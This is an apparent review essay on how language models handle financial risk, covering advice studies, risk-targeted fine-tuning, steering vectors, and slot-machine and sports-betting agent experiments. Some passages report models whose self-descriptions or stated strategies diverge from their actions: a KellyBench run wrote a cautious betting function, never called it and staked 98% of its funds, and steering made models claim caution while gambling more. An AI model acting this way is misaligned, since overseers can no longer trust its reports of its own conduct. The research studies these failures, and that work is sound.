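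An adviser can use a client's age and wealth to limit the risk in her portfolio without revising what she said about her attitude to risk. If a company does want to give a client's answers less weight, Bakshi and colleagues recommend that it calculate the adjustment outside the prompt, where it can check the result, and be able to explain it to the client. They also suggest that a suitability assessment report how much the recommendation would change if the client answered again. They don't claim that current rules require this.

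### Advice over a lifetime

All of these profiles state a risk tolerance, but real users often leave it out. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a language model and request advice on spending and investing. Only 40% mentioned their attitude to risk when they asked how to invest.

Choukhmane and colleagues then simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice for life. For each year from age 22 on, they took a prompt from a survey respondent similar to the simulated person in age, income and employment status, replaced its figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A smaller model turned the written advice into dollar amounts. The simulation then drew the person's income and investment returns for that year.

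On average, the advice was to put about 65% of savings into stocks, with the share declining after about age 45. This is closer to what economic theory recommends than the survey respondents' actual investments were. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and the average stock share across all respondents was about 30%. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated the risk aversion that would best explain the advice in a model of lifetime saving. They got an r of 5.3, and similar values for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

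Under the simple portfolio rule, someone with an r of 5.3 should have only 29% in stocks. The two figures are compatible because the lifetime model includes future wages and a state pension, which are usually much safer than stocks. Suppose a worker has $100,000 in savings and expects future income worth $123,000 today. If that income is as safe as a bond, putting $65,000 into stocks exposes 29% of her total wealth to the market. As she approaches retirement, she has less future income, so she should hold a smaller share of her savings in stocks. Her age matters even if her attitude to risk never changes, which supports Ross and Lo's complaint about advice that depends mostly on stated tolerance.

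Models can be bolder than ordinary savers and more cautious than professionals, so whether 65% is too bold or too cautious depends on the comparison. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared the portfolios that professional advisers and language models recommended for described clients. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the professionals did. This could cost clients up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years, with little reduction in long-term volatility.

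The wording of a prompt affected the advice too. GPT-5.2 recommended less in stocks when a woman had written the prompt than when a man had. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that did not reveal the writer's sex. A prompt written by a woman lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.96 percentage points in a single year when the label was held fixed. A female label lowered it by another 0.54 points when the prompt was held fixed. The effect of the prompt could reflect real differences in what the writers wanted, since men more often asked about stocks and women about safe deposits. The effect of the label has no such justification, although it is small compared with the effect of changing the risk answer.

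Free-form advice also varied more between runs than the single-number answers in the study by Bakshi and colleagues. When Choukhmane and colleagues ran the same person's prompt five times, the recommended stock share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. When they converted the same written advice into numbers five times, the standard deviation was only 1.6 points, so most of the variation came from the advice itself.

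GPT-5.2 also did little to keep a client's risk steady as markets moved. It tended to advise people on where to put new savings and seldom told them to rebalance what they already owned. As a result, the percentage of their portfolios in stocks drifted almost as much as it would have without any trading, even though the simulated people asked for new advice every year. When Choukhmane and colleagues replaced the respondents' prompts with a detailed one that stated the current portfolio and asked for professional advice based on portfolio theory, the advice on spending improved but not the advice on rebalancing.

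## Fine-tuning and editing internal activations

A user can prompt a model to take more or less risk, but this doesn't change the model itself. A developer with more access can also fine-tune the model or edit its activations. Fine-tuning trains the model on choices that fit the attitude the developer wants, which changes its weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how it responds. Activation editing leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular prompt. With either method, the developer can set the amount of risk as a number instead of relying on a word such as "cautious".

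### Building a training example

To train a model towards a target attitude, a developer chooses a utility function, works out which option it favours in each of thousands of lotteries, and trains the model to give those answers. Suppose the target is an r of 1, for which the utility of a payoff is its logarithm, and one of the questions offers these options:

- A: a 50% chance of $900 and a 50% chance of $100
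- B: a 50% chance of $400 and a 50% chance of $300

A has the higher expected value, $500 compared with $350. But its average utility is 0.5 × ln 900 + 0.5 × ln 100 = 5.70, which is lower than B's 5.85, so the correct answer for this target is B. For a slightly less risk-averse user with an r of 0.71, A is worth as much as a guaranteed $356 and B as much as a guaranteed $347, so the correct answer is A.

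Real choosers are not perfectly regular, and the recipe in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, by Yikai Wang, Xiaocheng Li and Guanting Chen, allows for this by making the answers partly random:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(U(A) − U(B))))

Here U is average utility and k is how sensitive the chooser is to differences in it. If k is 10, the target with an r of 1 picks A 19% of the time, so the answer would be B in about four in five copies of this question.

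Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to make the given answer more likely. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −ln P(B) for this question. If the model starts by giving B a probability of 30%, the loss is 1.20, and it falls to 0.51 once the probability reaches 60%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Liu and colleagues also used in their work on personas, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the training:

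loss = −ln σ(c × [ln(P(B)/P(A)) − ln(P₀(B)/P₀(A))]), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P₀ is the frozen copy's probability and c is a scaling constant. At the start, the two copies give the same probabilities, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. When the probability of B has risen from 30% to 60%, the bracket is 1.25 and the loss is 0.25 with c set to 1.

The formula that produced the labels can already answer lottery questions without a language model. The training is therefore useful only if the model applies the same risk attitude to decisions the formula can't score, such as whether a client should leave a secure job.

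### How well utility functions describe existing models

Researchers can also use the same formula in reverse, to search for the utility function that best explains a model's choices. Wang and colleagues did this for six small open models and checked how often the best function predicted choices they hadn't used to fit it.

| Model | Training | Best-fitting function | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
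| Llama-3.1-8B | Pre-training only | Epstein-Zin | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pre-training only | CRRA | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | Epstein-Zin | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | CRRA | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | Mathematics | Epstein-Zin | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | Saha | 60.1% |

They conclude that instruction-tuned models choose roughly as utility theory describes, while pre-trained models and those "aligned" with human feedback deviate from every function tested. The Llama pair supports the claim about instruction-tuned models. The Qwen pair is weaker evidence because the detailed results list identical scores for the tuned and untuned models on six of seven functions, probably because of a copying mistake.

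The comparison can't show whether alignment training with human feedback makes models cautious. The models in the human-feedback group are the last two in the table, and DeepSeek's is distilled, meaning it was trained to imitate a larger model. The paper also describes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is in the other group, as trained to align with human preferences. Wang and colleagues capped every answer at 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, which leaves a reasoning model no room to reason.

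Economists designed the Epstein-Zin formula for decisions over time, but for a single lottery it ranks options just as CRRA does, apart from tiny constants that keep the computation stable. For the tuned Llama model, the fitted r is about 3.5, so the model chooses like someone who values option A above, with its expected value of $500, at about $131. The separate CRRA fit predicted only 56% of the model's choices, which suggests that the search missed this value of r. On a standard 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, the model scored as average.

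### Training towards six attitudes

Wang and colleagues then trained all six models towards each of six targets. Three were CRRA functions, with an r of 1, 0.71 and −5. Two had constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which a person would pay the same premium to avoid a gamble of a given dollar size however rich she is. At payoffs around $500, the milder CARA target behaves like an r of 0.2 and the stronger one like an r of 4. The sixth target was a version of prospect theory. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the six models on new lotteries. The "ceiling" is the accuracy of the target function, which can't predict every label because the labels are partly random.

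| Target | Supervised | DPO | Ceiling | DPO, four options | Ceiling, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 78–86% | 85–92% | 94% | 73–79% | 86% |
| r = 0.71 | 78–89% | 86–94% | 97% | 77–83% | 92% |
| r = −5 | 75–94% | 94–98% | 100% | 79–86% | 100% |
| CARA, mild | 58–97% | 88–96% | 99% | 76–90% | 96% |
| CARA, strong | 66–94% | 86–92% | 99% | 81–94% | 96% |
| Prospect theory | 77–87% | 85–93% | 95% | 71–79% | 84% |

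Wang and colleagues put up to 40 of the target's choices in the prompt and instructed the models to follow the same attitude, but adding more examples did not improve any model's accuracy. Prompts that described a bold or cautious person did move questionnaire scores in the right direction, though Wang and colleagues consider this change qualitative rather than quantitative.

These accuracies look better than they are, because most pairs of lotteries are easy. In one of the study's two sets of questions, the two expected values are drawn independently, so always choosing the higher one, regardless of risk, would match a chooser with an r of 1 about four times in five. If the test used that set, supervised fine-tuning barely beat this rule, while DPO beat it clearly. In the other set, the options have equal expected values, so nearly every cautious target picks the one with the narrower spread,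 whether its r is 0.71 or 1. Scoring the model trained for an r of 0.71 against the choices of a target with an r of 1 would show whether training had taught the right amount of caution, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning may also come partly from cleaner data. According to the paper's appendix, the preferred answer in each DPO pair is the option with the higher utility, whereas the supervised labels include the random errors.

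Accuracy fell when the questions offered four lotteries instead of two. For the target with an r of −5, the models scored within about six percentage points of the ceiling with two lotteries, but 14 to 21 points below it with four. They still did far better than the 25% expected from guessing. But advice on a mortgage or a career differs from the training data much more than this small change of format does.

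### What else the training changes

Training on lotteries hardly changed how the models answered the 13-question test. The table compares the effects of the training and the prompts. A score of 18 or less counts as low risk tolerance and 33 or more as high.

| Model | Default | Cautious prompt | Bold prompt | Trained, r = 1 | Trained, r = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 24.9 | 28.9 |
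| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 22.5 | 28.1 |

Someone with an r of −5 is so risk-seeking that they would turn down a sure $440 for a coin flip between $500 and nothing. Training Llama to choose that way raised its questionnaire score by about three points, while telling it to answer as a character such as an aggressive young trader raised the score by more than 16. A company that checked the results with the questionnaire would conclude that the prompt had succeeded and the training had mostly failed, although only the training had made Llama's lottery choices match a target.

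The training also changed some answers outside the lotteries. Wang and colleagues gave the DOSPERT questionnaire to an untuned Qwen model and to three copies trained with DPO. The copy with an r of −5 rated itself most likely to take financial risks, while scores for health, recreation, ethics and social life changed much less. It also rated activities as less dangerous than the other copies did. An adviser that underestimates danger serves clients badly, even those who enjoy risk and want it to accept danger on their behalf.

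Fine-tuning can also change how a model describes its own attitude to risk. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that models trained on risky choices can come to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Kocielnik and colleagues cite this as a sign that training may strengthen an otherwise weak link between self-description and behaviour. The small shifts in the questionnaire scores above suggest that the strength of any such link depends on the training.

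A model fine-tuned on thousands of reckless answers could learn either that its user likes risk or that it should give bad advice. Both fit the training data, so only other questions can distinguish them. A model that has learned that its user likes risk will still choose $12 over $7 on the same terms, report the odds correctly, and recommend something safer to a user who says she is cautious. A model that has learned to give bad advice may fail all of these checks.

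The last check is especially important for the format Wang and colleagues used, because their training prompts addressed the model as "an economic decision-making agent" and described no user, so nothing in the data tied the risk-taking to one person's wishes. They warn that fine-tuning can make models forget knowledge or behave less safely, but they report no tests of their trained models for either problem.

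### Finding and adding a steering vector

At each of its layers, a model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which an experimenter adds to the model's own:

h′ = h + c × v

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the steering vector and c is the strength of the edit. If h were only three numbers long, (2, 1, 0), adding v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) with a strength of 5 would give (5, 1, 4). The model then continues its computation from the new numbers. A negative c pushes the activations in the opposite direction, so one vector can in principle make a model either bolder or more cautious.

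The simplest way to find a steering vector is to record the model's activations for words such as "gamble" and "danger", record them again for words such as "safety" and "caution", and subtract one average from the other. Zhu and colleagues compared this method with one based on the model's own choices. They had already used 3,000 choices by Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to map which gambles it favoured. They showed the model each gamble again, asked for one word on how appealing it was, and recorded the activations. They then fitted a regression to predict how much the model favoured each gamble from these activations, and used its coefficients as the steering vector. They built another vector in the same way from the model's stated certainty equivalents.

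They tested the vectors on four choices, including an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000 and a 5% chance of $100 against a sure $5, each also in a version with losses. Adding the vectors built from choices and from certainty equivalents made the model more likely to gamble, and subtracting them made it less likely. The vector built from words had little effect. This makes sense because a direction that separates the words "danger" and "safety" may represent the topic of a text and be unrelated to choosing.

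Zhu and colleagues picked each vector's best layer using the same four choices on which they report the effect, so the effect would probably be somewhat smaller on new gambles. The comparison between vectors is fairer, because they chose the layer for every vector this way.

The vector built from choices also changed the model's judgments of how dangerous 150 real activities were, such as bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. When the researchers pushed the model towards risk, it tended to play down the danger. For example, it completed a sentence about stealing a cable television connection by calling this "a slightly more minor offense" than some other kinds of theft. Zhu and colleagues present this as evidence that the edit carries over to distant tasks. But the edit doesn't isolate a taste for risk, because the model also gave lower estimates of the danger as it became bolder, as did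 the Qwen model trained for an r of −5.

### Do edits give finer control than prompts?

A sparse autoencoder allows more selective edits. It is a small, separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable idea and has its own steering vector. An experimenter can find a feature related to caution and increase it without changing the others.

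Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, used this method on the same Gemma model. They assigned 7,278 of the autoencoder's 131,072 features to 46 economic topics. For risk aversion, they chose a feature that a public database labels "avoidance and caution in various contexts". They then had the model choose between US Treasury bonds and a fund that tracks the American stock market, while they either strengthened the feature step by step or told the model to be more risk-averse by 10%, 20%, 30% and so on.

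The probability that the model would choose Treasuries rose gradually with the edit but in jumps with the prompt. The jumps persisted when Chen and colleagues used smaller steps and when they tested GPT-5.5. In another task, the model classified company news as good or bad for the share price. Without intervention, it called 67.6% of the items good. Strengthening or weakening a feature for positive sentiment moved this percentage between 58.4% and 77.4%, while instructions to be less optimistic cut it to 0.2% or less.

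The news result is good evidence that prompts can overshoot. The jumps in the investment choice are harder to judge, because an investor with a fixed utility function would also switch abruptly from one asset to the other once her risk aversion passed a certain point. A model with a 60% probability of choosing Treasuries gives its user either all Treasuries or none, rather than a portfolio with 60% in Treasuries. Asking the model what share to invest would be a better test of whether an edit can produce a moderate amount of risk.

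Chen and colleagues also argue that prompts affect unrelated ideas, which they call concept leakage. Telling the model to be 100% more risk-averse increased its activity on risk aversion most, but activity on other topics changed by up to half as much. These topics included passive investing and beta, a measure of how strongly an investment moves with the market. They may be related to risk aversion, since a cautious investor choosing between a stock index fund and bonds has good reason to think about both. An edit that adds a single feature's direction will also show little change in other features when measured at the same layer, regardless of what it changes in later layers.

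Their best evidence comes from questions that risk aversion should not affect. One offered two equally risky projects, worth $12 million and $7 million. The model chose the better project at every strength of the edit they tried, but when prompted instead, it switched to the worse one once the instruction to be risk-averse became strong enough. Treasuries and the worse project were both the second option in their lists, so an edit that just favoured the second option would have made the model choose the worse project. Instructing the model to change its risk aversion could also make it answer incorrectly when asked whether bond prices rise or fall with interest rates.

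*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) shows the same kind of mistake in a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, although the paper does not call it a mistake. Simulated players chose between a sure 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a prize that varied in size. The table shows the prize at which players began to prefer the gamble, and the value of r that would make someone switch at that prize under CRRA.

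| Condition | Prize at the switch | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | about 125 | 0.24 |
| Told to reason first | about 140 | 0.33 |
| Six worked examples, any mix of safe and risky | 97–101 | about 0 |
| Told to be "barely" risk-taking | no change | 0.24 |
| Told to be "slightly" risk-taking | 20–25 | none |
| Told to be risk-taking | about 20 | none |
| Two risk features strengthened | about 75 | −0.7 |
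| The same features, strengthened more | 65–70 | −1.6 to −1.1 |

Someone who gives up a sure 50 tokens for a 50% chance of 20 ends up with less whether they win or lose. No attitude to risk can justify that choice, so the players told to be "slightly" risk-taking were not following a preference. With the edits, players gambled only when the prize was above 50, where a risk-seeking person might reasonably do so. Fan and colleagues conclude that the edits give finer control than basic prompts, but that the advantage depends on the prompting method and the trait, because worked examples did shift players' behaviour by degrees in a bargaining game.

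In the lottery, changing how many of the six worked examples took the gamble had almost no effect. Whether none or all of them did, players switched at close to 100 tokens, where the two options have the same expected value. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found with up to 40 examples in the prompt, and suggests that the examples led the model to calculate rather than imitate.

In two studies with different models, strong instructions about risk led to choices that are wrong for everyone, while moderate edits did not. But the prompts in both studies were crude, because even a person couldn't tell how much risk to take from "slightly risk-taking" or "20% more risk-averse". It would be fairer to compare the edits with a prompt that gives a rule, such as taking a 50% chance of a prize only if the prize is at least three times the sure payment.

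### Whether an edit carries over to another task

The edits in these studies worked on questions similar to those the researchers had used to find or tune them. Kocielnik and colleagues tested how far such edits generalize, using their two gambling games, a card game and a game in which each pump of a balloon adds to the winnings but may burst the balloon. They compared every edit with random vectors of the same strength, because adding a large enough vector in any direction may change a model's answers.

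Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people had shifted questionnaire answers but not gambling. Vectors built from a model's own decisions in a game changed the gambling in all 16 combinations of method, model and game, with a median effect 42 times the typical variation among random vectors, but had little effect on the questionnaires. A vector built from one game kept only 7% of its effect when applied to the other.

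Vectors built from game instructions, such as to flip as many cards as possible, seemed to affect risk-taking in both gambling tasks and questionnaires. But much of the effect on gambling came from cues about quantity. When the researchers removed directions related to choosing larger numbers and similar cues, 32% of the effect remained. This kind of edit could appear to make a model bolder in any task where the riskier answer is the larger number, such as a question about what percentage to put in stocks.

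These results do not fit well with those of Zhu and colleagues, who derived a vector from choices between lotteries and found that it also changed ratings and free text. The studies used different models, and rating the danger of bungee jumping differs from rating one's own willingness to try it. Zhu and colleagues also compared their vector mainly with other purpose-built vectors, so it is unclear how much a random vector of the same size would have changed the ratings.

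Kocielnik and colleagues could also make a model's gambling contradict its questionnaire answers. They combined a vector that changes gambling with one that changes questionnaire answers and reversed the sign of the second. In 69% to 89% of these attempts, depending on the model, the model described itself as more cautious while gambling more, or as bolder while gambling less. A provider that edited its model and then checked the result with a questionnaire could therefore certify an assistant as cautious when it takes more risk than before.

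Edits may also work less well when one decision leads to another. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, studied generosity and patience rather than risk. In games where open models divided money with someone else, steering vectors reliably made them keep more, and personas had less effect. In a simulated job search, where a model had to accept a wage or wait for a better offer, its choices were less consistent and steering was less effective. An edit tuned on single lotteries may likewise be less effective when a model manages money over many steps.

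### Who can use each method

People who use an assistant through an app can only change the prompt. A company that builds on a closed model may be able to fine-tune it through the provider, as Ouyang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but it can't access the activations. Zhu and colleagues list this lack of access as a limitation of their method, and Kocielnik and colleagues used mid-size open models because of it. The provider of a closed model could edit its activations and offer customers a risk setting without giving them access to anything else inside the model.

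Each sparse autoencoder is trained for a particular layer of a particular model, so a developer who moves to a newer model needs a new autoencoder and has to find the right feature and strength again. Chen and colleagues used a set that Google had released for Gemma 2, and Fan and colleagues used one that Goodfire had trained for Llama 3.3.

The methods also differ in how easily they serve many users. Wang and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights for each target, so a bank that sorted its clients into five risk classes would need five sets. The strength of an edit to the activations is a single number, so it can change with every request. Both methods require the right number for each client, which Wang and colleagues propose to find with a survey. But Bakshi and colleagues found that many people answer differently when asked again, which would change the training target or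 the strength of the edit.

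## Repeated decisions after wins and losses

A user can say how much risk she accepts over a whole task, but an agent decides one step at a time. Suppose she accepts a 5% chance of losing all her money, and the agent must make ten independent decisions. If it accepts a 5% chance of ruin at every step, her total chance of ruin is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even though each decision is within her limit on its own. To keep the total at 5%, the agent would have to limit the risk at each step to about 0.5%.

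The total risk of ruin also depends on how the steps are related. If ruin at all ten steps would come from the same event, such as a market crash, the total stays at 5%. To follow a user's risk profile over a whole task, an agent therefore has to track the risks it has already taken and how they overlap.

The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tested models on a guessing game and found that small error rates per round largely determined the results when all ten rounds had to go right.

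### Accumulated risk, changed attitudes and changed wealth

Risk can build up in this way while the agent's attitude to risk stays the same. A change in attitude is a separate problem, and the dollar size of bets is a poor measure of it. Under CRRA, a user offered the same favourable bet again should stake the same share of her money. If she stakes $20 of her $100 and loses, she should next stake $16 of the remaining $80, and the smaller bet doesn't mean she has become more cautious. An agent that repeats the $20 bet has raised its share from 20% to 25%, and one that bets $30 to win the money back has raised it to 37.5%.

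Bigger changes can be reasonable too. If the user needs $75 for rent next week, she has only $5 to spare after the loss, and the agent should cut its bets sharply. A run of losses can also be evidence that the odds are worse than the agent thought. A researcher could isolate attitude to risk by comparing two games with the same stated odds in which the player now has $80, after losing money in one and winning it in the other. A player with a constant attitude would bet the same in both.

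### A slot machine that loses money

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) studied how six models bet after wins and losses. The latest version is a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference. The researchers call behaviour "addiction-like" if it matches clinical signs of problem gambling, such as raising bets after losses. They do not claim that models feel cravings.

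In the first task, a model started with $100 and chose in each round whether to bet on a slot machine or stop. A bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so it lost 10% of the stake on average. In one version every bet was $10, and in the other the model could bet from $5 to $100. The 32 prompts used every combination of five optional additions: the chance of winning, the size of the payout, a hint about hidden patterns, an instruction to maximise the reward, and an instruction to set a target. Each model played 1,600 games of each version. None of the prompts gave a user's risk tolerance, so the games test only how steady a model's own betting is.

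| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average rounds, $10 bets | Average rounds, chosen bets | Average chosen bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $10.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $44.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.1 | 27.5 | $17.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $20.00 |
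| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.6 | $23.80 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets. This comparison alone doesn't show why, because a player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to go bankrupt, and the models usually stopped sooner.

The models also went broke in different ways. About two fifths of Gemini 2.5 Flash's bankruptcies came from a single large first bet, before it had any loss to react to. Claude 3.5 Haiku's main problem was that its smaller bets added up over more than 27 rounds. It bet about $483 per game in total, which at an average loss of 10% means an expected loss of about $48, almost half of its starting money.

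Lee and colleagues also compared the share of its balance that a model bet before and after a loss. When models chose their own bet sizes, this share rose by an average of 58% after one loss, compared with 10% when every bet was $10. The 10% rise comes entirely from the smaller balance, since $10 is a larger share of $90 than of $100. Part of the 58% rise has the same cause. A model with $100 that loses a $30 bet and repeats it raises its share from 30% to 43%, a relative rise of 43%. The average also counts every fall in the share as zero, so a model whose bets went up and down at random would appear to chase losses. The researchers therefore describe this as a measure of exposure after a loss, not purely of rising bets.

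### The freedom to bet again

To check whether larger bets explained the bankruptcies, Lee and colleagues set the same maximum bet in both versions. Three of the models had to bet the maximum every time in one version and could bet any amount up to it in the other. The prompts included all five additions. The table shows average bankruptcy rates for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

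| Maximum bet | Must bet the maximum | May bet less |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| $30 | 4.7% | 42.0% |
| $50 | 33.3% | 55.3% |
| $70 | 7.3% | 52.7% |

Models went bankrupt more often when they could bet less, so the size of the permitted bets is not the cause. One reason is that models were less willing to bet when every bet had to be $70. GPT-4o-mini placed a bet in only 36% of those games and never bet again after a first loss. But Gemini played all or nearly all of its games under both rules, and its bankruptcy rate still rose from 20% to 62% when it could bet less. The prompt also mattered, since two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule when it had none of the five additions.

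Another experiment gave Llama 3.1 8B more freedom in steps, with 100 games for each rule and 200 for the second.

| Rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 | $67.80 |
| Choose one bet, up to $70, and keep it | 5% | 45% | 1.9 | $36.60 |
| Choose a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 | $30.90 |
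| Choose a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 | $31.10 |

Letting the model choose its first bet had little effect on how often it went bankrupt, and so did raising the maximum bet. The bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% when the model could change its next bet after seeing a result. Lee and colleagues conclude that this freedom matters because it lets the model chase its losses, as a gambler might.

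The jump could have happened without Llama raising its bets after losses, however. In this game, a player who bets a third of the original $100 every round goes broke within 15 rounds about 69% of the time. Most of the 85% could therefore come from Llama's willingness to keep playing a losing game at a steady stake. Fixing the number of rounds and comparing the bets would show how much loss chasing added. The cause matters when choosing a safeguard, because a limit on total losses stops both behaviors, but a rule against raising bets stops only loss chasing.

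### Targets, instructions and edits

In the second task, models could take their money and leave or choose one of three gambles that lose money on average. For the two open models, the gambles offered a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a 10% chance of nine times. Each has the same average loss, 10% of the stake, so a preference among them reflects a model's attitude to variation in payoffs, not a difference in expected value.

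Asking a model to set its own target nearly doubled bankruptcies, from about 19% to 36% of games. The four closed models account for most of the increase. GPT-4o-mini's bankruptcy rate rose from 16% to 50% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 21% to 42%, while Llama's rose from 7% to 11% and Gemma's stayed at 11%. An instruction to maximise the reward had almost no effect in this task. With a target, models also chose the gamble with the widest spread more often, in 38–42% of choices, up from 26–32%.

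This response makes some sense. When each bet loses money on average, a player who only wants to turn $100 into $200 has a better chance with a few large bets than with many small ones. But a player should also stop on reaching the target, and models raised theirs during play in 25% to 37% of the games in which they were asked to set one. A user who tells an agent to "set a goal and work towards it" may therefore unintentionally change how much risk it takes.

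Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the models that the slot-machine game loses money on average and that stopping at once gives the highest expected value. When the models could choose bets of up to $70, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2% with this instruction, Gemma's from 15% to zero and Llama's from 82% to 47%. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the instruction.

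Surprisingly, Llama still lost everything in almost half of its games, even though this instruction nearly gives the model the answer. Stating only the chance of winning and the payout helped much less, although a model could work out the expected loss from these two facts. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those with both facts had bankruptcy rates five to eight percentage points lower.

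The researchers then used steering vectors to change how much Llama and Gemma bet. For each model, they took the difference between activations from rounds in which it had bet unusually boldly for its balance and the stage of the game and activations from unusually cautious rounds. Adding this vector raised bets more than adding random vectors of the same size, though on Llama only the strongest edit did so. Removing the vector's direction from the activations cut Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%. Another vector, built from the internal features that best predicted bold betting, had no clear effect, so features that are useful for monitoring a model's risk-taking may not provide a way to control it.

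Each trial changed one bet early in a game, so the results don't show that an edit would prevent bankruptcy over a whole game. The vector that raised Gemma's slot-machine bets also made it less likely to take risks in the investment task. Lee and colleagues had predicted this reversal from the geometry of the vectors and count it as a success. But a developer who subtracted the vector to make Gemma safer could increase its risk-taking in other tasks.

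### Tests on models from 2026

All six of these models are now old, and more recent ones answer single lotteries differently. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) reports that newer models are mostly close to risk neutral. Offered a 50% chance of 20 tokens, every size of GPT-5.6 had a certainty equivalent within half a token of the risk-neutral value of 10. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and less stable. Its certainty equivalent changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts in one conversation or in separate ones, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not change.

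A risk-neutral model that knew the odds would leave Lee and colleagues' slot machine at once. When bets are favourable, though, risk neutrality can lead an agent to lose everything. Suppose an agent can bet repeatedly, with a 60% chance of doubling its stake and a 40% chance of losing it. It maximises expected value by staking all its money each time. After ten rounds, the expected value of $100 has grown to $619, but the chance of having any money left is only 0.6%. An agent with logarithmic utility would stake 20% of its money each time and have $122 after six wins and four losses. Few users would choose the first agent, even if its answers to single small lotteries looked sensible. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that lottery answers may not predict what models do as agents.

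Some evidence on longer tasks comes from Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*. They had five models bet on a past season of English Premier League football, one matchday at a time, with five runs per model. The instruction was to maximise the long-term growth of the betting fund. This is the aim of a chooser with logarithmic utility, or an r of 1, so the task did set an attitude to risk, though not one chosen by a user. The matching rule, known as the Kelly criterion, is

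share of the fund to bet = (b × p − (1 − p)) / b

where p is the chance of winning and b is the profit per pound staked if the bet wins. At p = 50% and b = 1.2, the rule gives 8.3%. If the true chance is 45%, the right bet is nothing, so an agent with poor forecasts can take far too much risk while following the rule exactly.

Every model lost money on average, with losses ranging from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 runs lost everything. Grady and colleagues found that poor forecasts were the main cause. But in seven runs, the model wrote code for the Kelly rule and never used it when placing bets. One run of Kimi K2.5 would have looked cautious to anyone checking its stated strategy. It wrote a correct function for betting a quarter of the Kelly amount, failed to call it, and later accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one match.

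The better runs bet less after losses. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its bets from 25% of the Kelly amount to 15% after a series of losses. Under the simple portfolio rule, this looks like a rise in r from 4 to about 6.7, but an agent whose attitude to risk stayed constant would also cut its bets if the losses had made it trust its forecasts less. In another run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it could not beat the bookmakers, then bet pennies for the rest of the season, which was the closest the rules allowed to stopping.

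Bankruptcy is also an ambiguous measure of risk preference in business simulations. In *YC-Bench* (2026), a test of long-term planning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt in two of three runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Sonnet had left one task open for 81 days without finishing or cancelling it, which shows poor management but isn't evidence that it likes risk.

### Profiles assigned for many rounds

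In two other experiments, researchers told the agents what attitude to take toward risk. *A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, from a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, assigned risk profiles to models that managed inventory over many rounds. It examined the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand cause larger swings in orders further up a supply chain. Risk-averse agents tended to hold as much stock as possible, and sharing information along the chain greatly reduced the swings in their orders. Agents with a risk-neutral profile, a risk-seeking profile or no profile did not differ significantly in how much they focused on their own profit.

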